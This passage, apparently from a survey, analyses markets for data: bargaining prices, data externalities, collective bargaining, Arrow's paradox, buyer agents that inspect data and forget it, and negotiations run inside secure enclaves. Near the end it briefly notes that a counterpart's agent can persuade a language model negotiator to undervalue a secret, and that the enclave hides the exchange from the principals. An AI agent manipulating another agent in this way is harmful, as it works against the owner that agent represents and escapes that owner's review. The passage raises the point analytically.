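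Without a deal, the substitute would leave the company with 45 − 10 = 35. Buying the laboratory's data must leave the company at least as well off, so it will pay at most 60 − 35 = 25. This assumes that the substitute would add nothing once the company had the laboratory's data. The laboratory still needs at least 20, so the range of possible prices shrinks from 20–60 to 20–25, and the equal-split price falls from 40 to 22.5.

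If the websites block the company's agent, the price returns to 40. Otherwise, each extra thousand in expected legal cost raises the most the company will pay by a thousand and the equal-split price by five hundred, as long as a deal is possible.

| Company's access to the substitute | Most it will pay the laboratory | Equal-split price |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and free of charge | 15 | No deal |
| Expected legal cost of 10 | 25 | 22.5 |
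| Expected legal cost of 30 | 45 | 32.5 |
| Blocked | 60 | 40 |

Blocking the substitute has a legal cost of 10 and creates no new data, because the company would have bought the measurements anyway. It moves 17.5 from the company to the laboratory. The main argument for blocking is that it encourages laboratories to produce more data later, since a laboratory that expects to earn 2.5 above its minimum has little commercial reason to test another 400 alloys.

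There is little evidence on the legal costs companies expect. In September 2025 Anthropic settled with authors and publishers over its unauthorised use of books. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list the settlement at $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. That is less than the $5,000 a title in a publisher's licence on the same list, but the two prices are not directly comparable because the settlement required Anthropic to delete the data. A single settlement also does not show how likely a company is to be sued.

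Many free substitutes are legal, so a data holder cannot block them. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas give examples such as the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures, and note that open datasets hold down prices in private markets. If a government paid for a public database of alloy corrosion, the laboratory might have nothing left to sell.

Better agents could also make substitutes for the data easier to obtain. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) expect AI to make it easier to find and extract value from public information. The agent that writes to the laboratory might also read approximate values off its published summary chart. The laboratory therefore has to consider how much it has already revealed, and some laboratories may respond by publishing less.

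### Simulated markets for training data

Baghcheband, Soares and Reis (2024), in *Machine Learning Data Market Based on Multiagent Systems*, criticize other ways of learning from scattered data for assuming that the data has no value and is shared for free. They built a simulated market in which each agent trains a model on its own data and can buy more from the others to improve it. The agents follow fixed formulas and are not language models.

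*CNP-MLDM*, by Baghcheband, Soares and Reis, describes a market that prices data using Gain-Shapley, which estimates how much each example contributes to a model's performance. Sellers announce a price and a valuation for a batch of data. A buyer scores each offer by dividing the valuation by the price and multiplying the result by its willingness to buy, then picks the offer with the highest score. If the buyer cannot afford the batch, it suggests a lower price, and the seller decides how far to reduce the size or quality of the data in return.

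The researchers tested this market on a standard collection of classification problems. Agents that traded predicted better than agents that did not, and their lead grew as they collected more data. A single agent with all the data did best, though the traders came close. These results show that sharing data helped the models, but not whether bargaining helped, because the test did not include agents that gave each other their data without bargaining.

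In a second experiment, *UxV-DPN* (Baghcheband, Soares and Reis, 2025) compared two ways of setting prices. Five agents with budgets of 1,000 each traded for 10 rounds, repeated 10 times, using 48 public datasets. Under the simple method, buyers accepted the seller's price if they could afford it and asked for a smaller batch if they could not. Under the new method, buyers could make one counter-offer.

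In the new method, the seller's price is its valuation of the data multiplied by a number that rises as the seller's budget runs down. The buyer's price is the same valuation multiplied by a number that depends on the buyer's willingness to pay, its model's accuracy and the share of its budget that remains. If the seller asks no more than the buyer's price, the buyer accepts. If the seller asks up to 25% more, the buyer offers its own price, and the seller accepts if that offer is within 25% of what it asked.

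For example, a seller that has spent 40% of its budget values a batch at 100 and asks 40.1. A buyer whose multiplier is 0.36 prices it at 36. The asking price is about 11% higher than that, so the buyer offers 36. The offer is about 10% below the asking price, and the seller accepts.

Agents using the new method were about 5% more accurate than agents that did not trade. Agents using the simple method were about 6% more accurate, but at nearly double the cost. Baghcheband and colleagues conclude that the new method is more cost-effective, which may be right for a buyer with a tight budget.

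The comparison is less favourable for the market as a whole. The five agents buy from each other, so halving the payments also halved what the sellers earned, and the group ended up with slightly less accurate models. A data holder might prefer the simple method.

The formulas also make both prices multiples of the seller's valuation, so the buyer never works out what the data is worth to its own model, which is mostly what bargaining over data is about. The valuation cancels out when the agents compare prices, so a useless batch and an excellent one are equally likely to sell if the agents' budgets and accuracies are the same. A seller that has spent nothing also asks only a thousandth of its valuation, which may explain some of the low payments.

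Baghcheband and colleagues also acknowledge that all the agents learned in the same way and had the same budget, that none was malicious, and that the bargaining stopped after one counter-offer. The experiment is one of the few in which agents bargain over data, but it provides little evidence about how a company and a laboratory with different needs and private information would bargain.

### What one person's data reveals about others

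Selling data about people can affect others who took no part in the sale. If a hospital sells a drug company blood results showing that a patient has an inherited condition, the company can also better guess whether her brother has it. Economists call this a data externality. It can lower the price of the brother's data, because he has less left to conceal.

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models the value of data when a platform makes people take-it-or-leave-it offers for it. The platform wants to predict a trait of each person, and the paper measures leaked information by how much the platform's squared prediction error falls. The platform values each unit of leaked information at 1, and a person values each unit of her privacy at v.

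In the case with two people, each person's data is a noisy reading of her trait, and ρ is the correlation between the traits. When both sell, the platform pays each of them

v × (2 − ρ²)² / (2 × (4 − ρ²)).

With v = 1, the price is 1/2 if the traits are unrelated, about 0.41 if the correlation is 0.5, and 1/6 if the traits are identical. The price stays above zero even for identical traits, because each reading is noisy and a second one still improves the prediction. When the correlation is above about 0.85, the platform pays less in total for both people's data than it would for one person's data alone.

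The price can be low even when people value their privacy highly. Suppose the two people's traits are identical and each values privacy at 3, three times what the information is worth to the platform. The platform offers each of them 0.5. If one sells, the other loses 1.5 in privacy even if he refuses to sell. By selling too, he loses only another 0.5, so he accepts. Each ends up losing 2 in privacy and receiving 0.5.

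Both people would be better off if neither sold. It is also stable for both to refuse at the same price, because anyone who sold alone would lose 1.5 and be paid 0.5. The model assumes that when either outcome is stable, the platform gets the one it prefers. This assumption makes the result more pessimistic, but it may be realistic for millions of strangers who cannot agree to refuse together.

In this model, data sales are efficient if everyone values privacy less than the platform values the information, although the platform keeps more of the gain. They are also efficient if the people who value their privacy most have traits unrelated to anyone else's. In other cases the market can be wasteful, and competition between platforms does not solve this problem and may make it worse.

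*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) studies an intermediary that buys data from consumers and sells it to a producer. The intermediary has to pay each person only for the effect of her own disclosure on herself. As the number of consumers grows, each person's data adds less to the overall picture, and the gap between the price of the data and its social value widens. With very many consumers, the intermediary captures the full value of the information.

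The effect on others can also be good. Bergemann and colleagues give the example of drivers whose location data helps others avoid traffic. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026) describes a retailer that shares customer data with an insurer. Each customer values insurance at either 3 or 1, and the insurer charges 3 if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the customer values insurance at 3. Data about one shopper can raise the insurer's estimate for similar people above one in three or lower it below, so some pay more and others pay less.

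In Sun's model, the best policy is to let people veto the use of someone else's record to set their price. This does better than banning disclosure or leaving it unregulated, because people would veto only the uses that harm them. In practice, a customer would have to find out that the insurer was using a stranger's record before she could veto it.

All three models are theoretical, and none estimates how much actual data prices have fallen. But they suggest a limit to what a personal agent could achieve. An agent bargaining for the brother might get him more than the minimum, but it could not take back what his sister's data had revealed.

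### Bargaining as a group

The two universities with overlapping alloy data have a similar problem, though theirs is about money rather than privacy. Each needs at least 20 for its dataset. If the company can buy dataset B for 20, it gains 40, so it will pay no more than 20 for A. It can use A the same way when it bargains over B, so competition pushes both prices down to 20.

Suppose the universities negotiate together. The two datasets are worth 80 to the company and the universities need 40 between them, so the equal-split price is 60, or 30 each. The company's gain falls from 40 to 20. If the company also had the free substitute that left it with 35, it would pay at most 45 for the pair, and each university would get only 21.25. Negotiating together therefore helps the universities little while the company can get similar data elsewhere.

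Vincent and colleagues propose that groups of journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users pool their data and appoint a trusted intermediary to negotiate with AI companies over permitted uses, reporting and payment. The groups would also try to stop companies from training on the data without negotiating. Vincent and colleagues argue that competition otherwise drives the price of information towards the cost of copying it, which is close to zero, and leaves too little reason to produce more.

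The most immediate obstacle is competition law, which often forbids sellers from agreeing on prices. Vincent and colleagues call legal concerns perhaps the most fundamental obstacle and ask regulators to state that such groups are allowed. They also concede that collective action could create unhealthy "labor cartel" conditions. The alloy company could fairly complain that the universities raised their prices without offering better data.

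A group can also keep useful data from being used. If the universities held out for 90, the company would walk away and everyone would lose. Jones and Tonetti's work supports this objection, because leaving non-rival data unused wastes something many people could have shared. They favour giving consumers property rights in their data. In their model, consumers who weigh privacy against income sell widely enough to come close to the best outcome.

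That conclusion conflicts with *Too Much Data*, in which individual sellers give away too much about each other. Which model fits better depends on the data. Alloy measurements raise no privacy concerns, so the main danger is that too few people get to use them. For inherited diseases, what one person's data reveals about relatives matters more, and the argument for a joint decision is stronger. Even then, Acemoglu and colleagues propose alternatives to a joint decision. Taxes tailored to each person would work in theory but are impractical, so they suggest a mediator that removes what a person's data reveals about others before passing it on.

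RadicalxChange's *Sectoral Data Bargaining* supports intermediaries of this kind and a right for everyone to opt out of them. That right protects people from a group they disagree with, but people who leave and sell their own data can reveal a good deal about those who stay. RadicalxChange, where Prewitt works, is involved in pilots with UK choirs and with news organisations. Its account of the pilots describes the legal framework and a planned tool for managing permissions but gives no prices, so it is too early to say whether such groups can get better terms.

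Even a successful group may not pay the people who made the data. Of 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, only 7 compensated the original creators. Journalists at Le Monde won a 25% share of the revenue through union pressure. A university that gets 30 for its measurements could keep all of it unless the scientists have negotiated a share.

Vincent and colleagues note that a group needs a reasonable estimate of what its data is worth before it can judge an offer. The value depends on how much the data improves the buyer's result, and the buyer usually knows far more about that than the group does.

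## Judging data before paying for it

The alloy company knows best what corrosion measurements would do for its products, but it has seen only a summary chart of the university's data. The university's scientists can best judge the quality of the measurements because they remember which instrument drifted and which readings they had to repeat. The company would pay up to 60 for accurate measurements (amounts in the alloy examples are again in thousands of dollars), but it has to make an offer before it can tell whether they are accurate.

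### Arrow's paradox

The economist Kenneth Arrow described this difficulty for information of any kind in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He wrote that "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then the purchaser has acquired it without paying. An engineer who has read that alloy 212 corrodes least cannot return that knowledge the way a buyer can return a used microscope after trying it.

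Arrow conceded that the problem would disappear if sellers could fully control how others used their information. The university could then show the company the whole table and sue if the company used a result without paying. But he doubted that the law could go that far, and gave an example close to the alloy case. Suppose tests show that a metal resists high heat, and this prompts a second inventor to test chemically related metals. The second inventor is using the first result, but patent law would have to be extraordinarily complex to make him pay for it.

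Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's paradox and markets for nonproprietary information*, replies that the paradox is rarely this severe, because a seller can usually describe information without giving it away. "Corrosion rates of 400 named alloys after a year in seawater" tells the company what it would get and reveals none of the rates. The remaining doubts are about the seller. Leppälä calls the chance that the seller has the knowledge its capability, and the chance that it will honestly hand the knowledge over its reliability. The most a buyer should pay is then

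relevance × capability × reliability,

where relevance is what the correct information is worth to the buyer. If the company thinks there is an 80% chance that the laboratory measured properly and a 90% chance that it will send the real results, it should pay at most 60 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 43.2.

This helps to explain why people buy weather forecasts and market reports unseen, but it applies better to a single fact, which is either right or wrong, than to a dataset. If 30 of the 400 readings are wrong, the table could be worth nearly 60 or almost nothing, depending on whether the reading for alloy 212 is one of them.

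### Samples, descriptions and reputation

Data marketplaces commonly let sellers offer a sample, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). With data on 20 of the 400 alloys, the company could check the format and compare the readings with any tests of its own. But the laboratory might pick the 20 alloys it measured most carefully. A random sample would be fairer, but it has a one in twenty chance of including the best alloy, and the company may only want to know which alloy that is.

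*Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (2026) models competing sellers who choose how many free samples to offer. It points out that promising samples in advance is risky for a seller who does not fully control the quality of its data. The model also assumes that buyers use the samples only to judge quality, not in their final analysis. A licence can require this, but the laboratory would struggle to check whether the company had complied.

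The laboratory could also sell the table in pieces, so that the company pays for each batch of alloys after seeing the previous one. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2010) show in *Selling Information* that a seller with no property rights can capture a substantial share of the value by revealing hard evidence gradually. With a mediator, the seller can capture all of the value.

A written description is easier to provide than a sample, but also easier to fake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a datasheet, a standard document describing how a dataset was collected, doesn't help buyers tell good sellers from bad ones if both can write one equally easily. It becomes informative when an auditor checks it, because false claims then have consequences for the seller.

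Many buyers judge data by who is selling it. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025) says that buyers of hospital data "price the dataset by pricing the seller", so a top-ranked hospital can charge more. A little-known hospital with excellent records would get too little for them. Reputation is an even less reliable guide online, where a seller caught cheating can come back under a new name. *Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange* (2026) adds that one fraudulent dataset can harm many buyers at once because it is so easy to copy.

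### How a market unravels

Arrow noted that a buyer who cannot inspect information may pay the average value of that kind of information. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how paying for average quality can drive good products out of a market, with used cars as his example.

Suppose many laboratories sell corrosion datasets whose values to a buyer are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each laboratory will accept no less than two-thirds of what its data is worth to the buyer. Buyers cannot tell the datasets apart, so they offer the average value, 50. Laboratories whose data is worth more than 75 won't sell at that price, so they leave. The remaining datasets are worth 37.5 on average, and when buyers offer that, laboratories with data worth more than about 56 leave too. The price falls to about 28 and keeps falling until only worthless data remains, even though every lost sale could have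 benefited both sides.

Whether the market collapses depends on the lowest price sellers will accept. If each laboratory would sell for half of what its data is worth, even the best would accept 50, and nobody would leave. *Adverse Selection with Quality Variance* (2026) derives the rate that buyers must pay, relative to average quality, to stop a market from falling all the way to its lowest quality. Sellers of data may accept relatively little for a second copy, but a laboratory that fears helping a rival would want more and be among the first to leave.

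Akerlof's argument also depends on sellers knowing how good their products are. *Neither Consent nor Property* points out that data sellers often don't know how useful their data would be to a given buyer. A laboratory that can't tell whether its data is above average has little reason to withdraw it. Unravelling therefore seems most likely when buyers are unsure about something the laboratory does know, such as whether an instrument was faulty.

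### Buyers that can forget

A buyer could inspect information safely if it could forget what it had seen. *Reinforcement Learning from Information Bazaar Feedback*, a post on the forum LessWrong, credits an earlier comment with the idea of deciding on a purchase while under a drug that blocks long-term memory. A language model already keeps nothing from one session to the next unless the software around it saves something, so a company could start a temporary copy, let it read the data, and keep only its decision.

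Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, built a simulated marketplace around this idea. Weiss, Rahaman and colleagues (2024), in *Redesigning Information Markets in the Era of Language Models*, presented the work at a conference later that year. A purchase has five stages:

1. Query. A buyer agent receives a question and a budget from its principal and posts a request on a bulletin board.
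2. Offers. Seller agents search their documents and reply with passages. Each offer contains the full text, a price and a score for how well it matches the question.
3. Inspection. The software narrows the offers to three. A language model reads them alongside their prices and decides whether to buy each one.
4. Purchase or deletion. The seller receives the price of each passage the agent accepts, and the system erases the others from the agent's memory.
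5. Answer. The agent may ask follow-up questions and buy more passages. It then writes an answer using only what it has bought.

The goods were passages from 725 research papers about language models. Buyers could inspect the goods, but they could not bargain because sellers could not change their posted prices in response to demand. A language model had written each question from a particular passage, so the market was certain to contain at least one good answer, which real buyers cannot assume.

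### What the 2024 experiments found

The experiments used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, all now several generations old. The results are mainly of historical interest, and there appears to be no published replication with newer models.

To test whether inspecting data improves purchases, the researchers offered agents three passages, one of which was certain to answer the question. Some agents could read the passages before buying, while others saw only the paper and section titles. With reading allowed, Llama 2 bought the right passage alone 18% more often, GPT-4 17% more often and GPT-3.5 5% more often. Llama 2 also bought the right passage together with others 13% less often, so some of its improvement came from buying fewer extras.

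Inspection also improved the final answers for the same spending, especially when agents spent more. The researchers gave Llama 2 agents budgets from 10 to 200 credits in a market where a passage cost about 10 on average. Bigger budgets led to better answers, but without inspection, answers stopped improving once an agent had spent about 50 credits. GPT-4 judged the answers, and two people who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with it about as often as they agreed with each other.

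In the price test, the two alternatives cost 10 each and the price of the right passage ranged from 0 to 80. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to the alternatives as the right passage became more expensive. Llama 2 avoided cheap passages in favor of moderately priced ones, perhaps because it treated a low price as a sign of low quality.

The researchers also tested whether the models would waste money by buying two rewordings of the same passage. At equal prices, GPT-4 and Llama 2 avoided this, but GPT-3.5 did so reliably only when told to write a debate between a character who wanted the best information and one who wanted to save money. When one version cost more, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 made more errors. The order of the offers also affected the models' choices. In a test of only ten questions, Llama 2 favoured the last passage and GPT-3.5 tended to reject the first. A seller that knew this could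 gain sales by controlling where its offer appeared.

Rahaman and colleagues also prove that inspection never makes a buyer worse off, but they assume that seeing a passage can never make it less desirable. Buyers inspect a dataset mainly to find out whether it is worse than the seller claims, and the assumption rules that out. The experiments therefore support inspection better than the proof does.

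### What forgetting changes

In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) use game theory to analyse forgetting. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories. The other players can see someone take it, and that person remembers taking it.

Suppose the alloy company must choose between alloys A and B, only one of which resists seawater. Each is equally likely to be the right one. Choosing correctly is worth 60 and choosing wrongly is worth nothing, so a guess is worth 30 on average. The laboratory knows the answer and asks for 20. If it shows the company the answer first, the company's gain depends on what it can remember afterwards:

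| Company's decision after inspecting | Remembers the answer | Forgets the answer if it declines |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Decline | 60 | 30 |

If a company can remember the data it was shown, it does better by declining to buy. The laboratory can foresee this, so it shows nothing and there is no sale. Paying becomes the better choice for the company if it forgets what it saw.

To keep both sides honest, Schlegel and Sun add an escrow. The company pays the 20 to a third party before inspecting the data. If it keeps the data, the laboratory gets the money. If it declines, it gets the money back only after forgetting what it saw. Their game also allows for information that is useless to this buyer but valuable to someone else. The buyer declines and forgets it, so the seller can still sell it elsewhere.

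A seller can also earn more by forgetting what its customers bought. Suppose a laboratory sells one update this year and another next year to a customer who values each at the same amount, somewhere between 0 and 1. A laboratory that remembers will raise its price next year if the customer buys now, so the customer has a reason to hold back. In Schlegel and Sun's example, this laboratory charges 0.3 in the first year, then 0.6 if the customer bought and 0.3 if not, and earns 0.45 on average over the two years. A laboratory that forgets its customers charges 0.5 each year and earns an average of 0.5 over the same period.

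### Buying information about the offer

A buyer that reads the data may still misjudge it. Suppose the company thinks an alloy has a 10% chance of lasting 20 years at sea, and a test result from the laboratory raises its estimate to 40%. The laboratory knows that the test lasted only a week, and learning this would lower the company's estimate to 20%. The result looks more valuable without that fact, so the laboratory has a reason to leave it out. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) uses an abstract example with these probabilities to show that inspection alone does not remove the seller's advantage.

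Their solution is to let the inspecting agent buy information about the offers. In the alloy case it would work like this:

1. The company posts its decision, which alloy to make, and receives offers of data.
2. It starts a temporary agent that reads the offers and has to decide which to buy.
3. The temporary agent posts that decision to the market as a new question. Another laboratory might offer to sell the fact that the test lasted only a week.
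4. A second temporary agent reads the new offers and can ask the market about them in turn, down to a fixed depth.
5. The deepest agent chooses first and passes what it buys up the chain. Each agent uses everything bought below it, and the company finally chooses an alloy using all the purchased information.

Information that helps an agent judge an offer must also reach the person making the final decision. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh illustrate this with a diner choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. One offer contains the fact that legumes are toxic, and another, further down the chain, contains the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the second fact is used only to judge the first and never reaches the diner, the diner learns that legumes are toxic and settles for rice. With both facts, the diner chooses boiled legumes, the best meal.

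Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a buyer who does not yet know what the market will offer should expect to do at least as well with this method as with any other that bases each choice on purchased information rather than on unpaid offers about that choice. The proof assumes that the buyer reasons perfectly about probabilities. It also takes the offers as given, so it does not show that anyone would come forward with the fact about the week-long test. The researchers have built a working server for the method, but their results are mainly mathematical and do not measure whether buyers choose better data.

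Each extra level also costs money. *Paying to Know* (2026) proposes that shopping agents pay step by step for verified product information. It describes deciding what to buy next and when to stop as the central open problem, and suggests that an agent consult its owner when the cost of further checking approaches the value at stake. If the alloy data is worth 60 and costs 40, the company would gain only 20 by buying it, so it should not spend 25 finding out whether to buy.

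### Whether the laboratory can trust the buyer to forget

In the 2024 marketplace, forgetting was a rule of the simulation, so nobody had to check it. In a real deal, the alloy company might run the agent on its own computers. Even if the temporary agent forgot everything, the company's software could keep a log of what the agent had read, and the firm hosting the language model might keep another. The laboratory therefore needs proof that no copy survived, either from a neutral operator that both sides trust or from a secure enclave, an area of the processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

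A company can learn the result without buying the data, even if its agent perfectly deletes what it inspected. Suppose the company plans to make alloy A unless the data favours B, and tells its agent to buy only if the result would change that plan. If B is the right alloy, the agent pays 20. If A is right, the agent declines and forgets the data, but the company can infer the result from the refusal. It always ends up with the correct alloy and pays only half the time. The laboratory could respond by charging 40, which would bring its average revenue back to 20. Alternatively, the agent could judge only the methods and completeness of the data and ignore which alloy wins, but it would then be worse at judging what the data is worth.

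*Reinforcement Learning from Information Bazaar Feedback* acknowledges this problem: the decision to buy correlates with the content. It suggests that the leak matters less for ideas than for answers, because there are many more possible ideas. The alloy company wants experimental results, which are answers, so this data is particularly exposed. The request can also reveal useful information to the laboratory. Schlegel and Sun give the example of an oil company whose wish to buy a house suggests that there is oil underneath. Similarly, an alloy company that asks only about nickel alloys tells the laboratory something about its plans.

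Repeated inspections leak more data. An agent that can decline in two ways, for example "too expensive" or "not relevant", can use each inspection to send out the answer to one yes-or-no question. Ten such answers can place an alloy's corrosion rate in one of 1,024 narrow bands, so about 4,000 free inspections could recover a good approximation of the whole table without the agent buying anything.

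The laboratory could limit the number of inspections, charge for each one, and allow the agent to return only "buy" or "decline". A limit works only if the laboratory can recognise the same company under different names. Schlegel and Sun avoid this problem by assuming that a player can use the pill only once.

### Inspecting a dataset for training

A passage that answers a question is unusually easy to inspect, because a language model can read it and judge whether it helps. The corrosion table is harder to inspect: an agent could look for gaps and impossible values, and compare the readings with the company's own tests, but carefully invented numbers might pass these checks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a buyer cannot verify a dataset's accuracy and consistency from the file alone.

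A company can judge training data most directly by training a trial model on it together with the company's own data and testing the result. That may take far more computation than reading three passages, and the trial model may be able to predict the corrosion rates. If the company declines to buy, it has to delete the model as well as the data. The 2024 marketplace's success with short passages is therefore weak evidence that inspecting and forgetting would work for training data.

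A buyer can also leave part of the judgement until after delivery. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) proposes an auction in which sellers state a price and a quality, and the buyer checks the stated quality against the data it receives. In the model, stronger checks lead sellers to exaggerate less. The laboratory would no longer have to worry about a buyer that inspects the data and then declines to buy it, but it would have to trust the company to carry out the checks honestly.

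## Bargaining inside secure hardware

A secure enclave could prove to the laboratory that the alloy company's agent will not retain the measurements if there is no deal. Both sides' agents can also negotiate inside the enclave, on hardware that neither side can inspect during the negotiation.

### Enclaves and attestation

On an ordinary computer, whoever controls the operating system can read anything in memory. In an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, the processor is meant to prevent this by encrypting the memory and stopping other programs from changing it. Intel and AMD sell server processors with this feature, and Nvidia sells AI chips with it. Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which the protection slowed Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7%, so running a language model in an enclave is practical.

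The laboratory cannot see into the enclave either, so it needs evidence of what is running there. The processor provides this through attestation, a signed statement that identifies the program. In the alloy case it would work roughly like this:

1. The two sides agree on a program for the negotiation and compute its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. A host, such as a cloud company, loads the program into an enclave. The processor computes the fingerprint of what it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for.
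3. The laboratory checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its own.
4. If they match, the laboratory encrypts its measurements so that only this enclave can read them, and sends them.

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it is safe. If the agreed program contained a line that copied every message to an outside log, the attestation would still pass. Each side therefore needs someone who can read the code. The language model also has to run in protected hardware, because an agent that called a model on another firm's ordinary servers would send the measurements out of the enclave.

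### The NDAI model

*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to work out what two parties would do if they could bargain in this way. The name combines AI with NDA (non-disclosure agreement). The paper's example is an inventor looking for an investor, but the model applies to any secret that a buyer could use without paying after seeing it.

Most of the researchers list commercial affiliations, including Pantera Capital, which invests in cryptocurrency companies; Teleport and Flashbots, which build software for blockchains and enclaves; and the AI company Nous Research. Anyone can check the algebra, but there is reason to look closely at the assumptions because such firms could benefit if more people used enclaves.

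In the model, a secret is worth w to the buyer, where w can be anything from 0 to 1. Only the seller knows w. If there is no deal, the seller can still use the secret to get a fraction a of that value. Without an enclave, the inspection paradox prevents a sale, so the seller reveals nothing and gets a × w, and the buyer gets nothing.

With an enclave, the deal goes as follows:

1. Both sides choose whether to delegate to agents in the enclave. If either refuses, there is no disclosure.
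2. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the seller gives its agent the secret.
3. The seller's agent shows the secret to the buyer's agent, and the two bargain over the price.
4. Each agent signals either "accept" or "exit".
5. If both accept, the enclave releases the secret to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either exits, or time runs out, the enclave deletes everything.

The agents settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which here splits the gain from the deal equally. The buyer's fallback is 0 and the seller's is aw, so the deal creates a gain of w − aw = (1 − a)w. The seller receives its fallback plus half the gain:

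aw + (1 − a)w / 2 = (1 + a)w / 2.

The seller's share of the value is therefore (1 + a)/2. If the secret is worth 0.8 and a is 0.4, the share is 0.7 and the price is 0.56. Without a deal, the seller would have had 0.32 and the buyer nothing, so each gains 0.24. The original alloy example also fits the formula. The laboratory needed $20,000 for data worth $60,000, so a is one third, the share is two thirds and the price is $40,000.

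In this model, the company and the laboratory agree on the same price they would have reached if the company had known the data's value and the laboratory had trusted the company. The enclave makes the deal possible without favouring either side. The laboratory also has no reason to withhold anything, because its payment rises with the value of what it discloses.

The result depends on the buyer's agent being able to judge the secret's value after seeing it, which is hard when the secret is a table of measurements. An enclave would help with that too, because the agent could train a trial model on the data inside it, and the enclave would delete both the model and the data if there was no deal.

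A buyer could also try to get more than its half of the gains by giving its agent a small budget. Suppose the buyer of the secret worth 0.8 sets a budget of 0.4. The seller's agent might accept, because 0.4 is more than the 0.32 it would get without a deal. The buyer's gain would then rise from 0.24 to 0.4. Stephenson and colleagues reply that the seller could disclose only as much as the budget would buy, or demand to see the budget first. The laboratory could disclose only some of its 400 alloys, but it could not hold back part of a single fact, such as the name of the best alloy.

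Cryptography can protect a secret without special hardware. For example, the laboratory could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that at least one of its alloys meets a certain standard without revealing which. Stephenson and colleagues object that a buyer has to know which questions to ask. Proof that something lifts 10,000 pounds on very little petrol does not show that it is a forklift, because an elephant would also fit that description. The proven statement can also be valuable, because a rival that learns that a resistant alloy exists knows that the search is worth continuing. In an enclave, the buyer's agent can look at the whole secret and decide what to ask next.

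### How valuable a secret can be

An enclave is only as trustworthy as the firm that runs it. Stephenson and colleagues therefore suggest splitting the secret among several enclaves, each run by a different provider, so that nobody can read it without combining pieces from at least k enclaves. The providers could still collude to steal the secret, so it matters when collusion would be profitable.

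Suppose each provider that breaks into its own enclave has an independent chance p of detection. The chance that all k of them escape detection is (1 − p)^k, and the chance that someone detects at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If they escape, they sell the secret and each gets w/k, where w is now its value in dollars. If anyone detects them, each pays a penalty C. Collusion does not pay as long as

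(1 − p)^k × w/k ≤ (1 − (1 − p)^k) × C,

which rearranges to

w ≤ k × (1 − (1 − p)^k) × C / (1 − p)^k.

With k = 3, p = 0.1 and a penalty of $10 million, the providers have a 72.9% chance of escaping the penalty and a 27.1% chance of paying it. A secret is safe from them if it is worth less than about $11.2 million. That limit would be $1.1 million if a single provider could read the secret, and about $35 million if it took five.

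The paper gives the same threshold, but that threshold does not follow from the inequality printed next to it. The inequality uses p^k, the chance that all k breaches are detected, when it should use the chance that at least one is. In this example, the printed inequality would put the limit at about $30,000, and the alloy measurements would be too valuable to protect.

In an appendix, Stephenson and colleagues estimate the limit for real cloud companies. They assume that a provider caught stealing would lose its entire enclave business, which they value at $7.5 billion for each of five providers. They also assume that each breach has a 0.5% chance of detection, and that the overall chance rises faster than the number of providers involved. On these figures, three providers could not expect to profit from stealing a secret worth less than about $1 billion. The researchers call their assumptions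 "somewhat ad hoc", and the estimate is sensitive to them. It falls to about $340 million if breaches are detected independently, as in the formula above.

In the model, the seller of a secret worth more than the limit discloses only a part worth no more than the limit. But the limit should be compared with the total value of everything that one round of collusion would expose. If the same three enclaves held 200 datasets worth $60,000 each, the total would be $12 million, which is above the $11.2 million limit even though each dataset is far below it.

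### Agents that make mistakes

So far both agents have done exactly what their principals wanted. Stephenson and colleagues also consider a buyer's agent that aims for the right price but misses by a random amount. To limit the damage, the seller's agent rejects any offer below the seller's share, and the budget caps what the buyer's agent can pay. Since the buyer does not know the secret's value in advance, the appendix sets the cap at the price of the most valuable possible secret, which is 0.7 when a is 0.4.

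In the earlier example, the secret is worth 0.8 and the right price is 0.56. If the buyer's agent tries to pay 0.90, the cap reduces the payment to 0.70 and the buyer still gains 0.10. If the agent offers 0.46, the seller's agent exits and the enclave deletes everything, which leaves the seller with 0.32 instead of 0.46. Random errors make the offer too low half the time, so half of the deals fail. The seller could save most of these deals by accepting anything above 0.32, but a buyer that knew this would offer 0.33 on purpose.

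Stephenson and colleagues describe the arrangement as surprisingly robust. They find that when the seller's share is 0.6, the buyer still gains on average with errors of up to 0.6 in either direction with the cap, and up to 0.4 without it. At a share of 0.7, the same method gives limits of about 0.36 with the cap and 0.30 without it, so the cap helps much less. The average price at that share is 0.35, so with the cap, an agent's error could be as large as the average price before its principal would be better off not taking part.

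For larger errors, the claim of robustness is weaker. The appendix works out the case in which errors range up to twice the seller's share s. The buyer's average gain is then

(6 − 11s) / 24,

which is positive only if s is below 6/11, or about 0.545. Since s equals (1 + a)/2, this requires a seller that would keep less than about 9% of the value without a deal. At a share of 0.7, the buyer would lose about 0.07 per negotiation.

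The model also assumes that errors are random, but the other side's agent can persuade a language model to make a mistake. The budget cap does not protect a seller whose agent has been persuaded to undervalue the secret. Neither principal would find out, because the enclave releases the final agreement but not the conversation. A laboratory that normally reviews old e-mails to improve its negotiating could not review these exchanges.

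### Whether agents recognise a safe enclave

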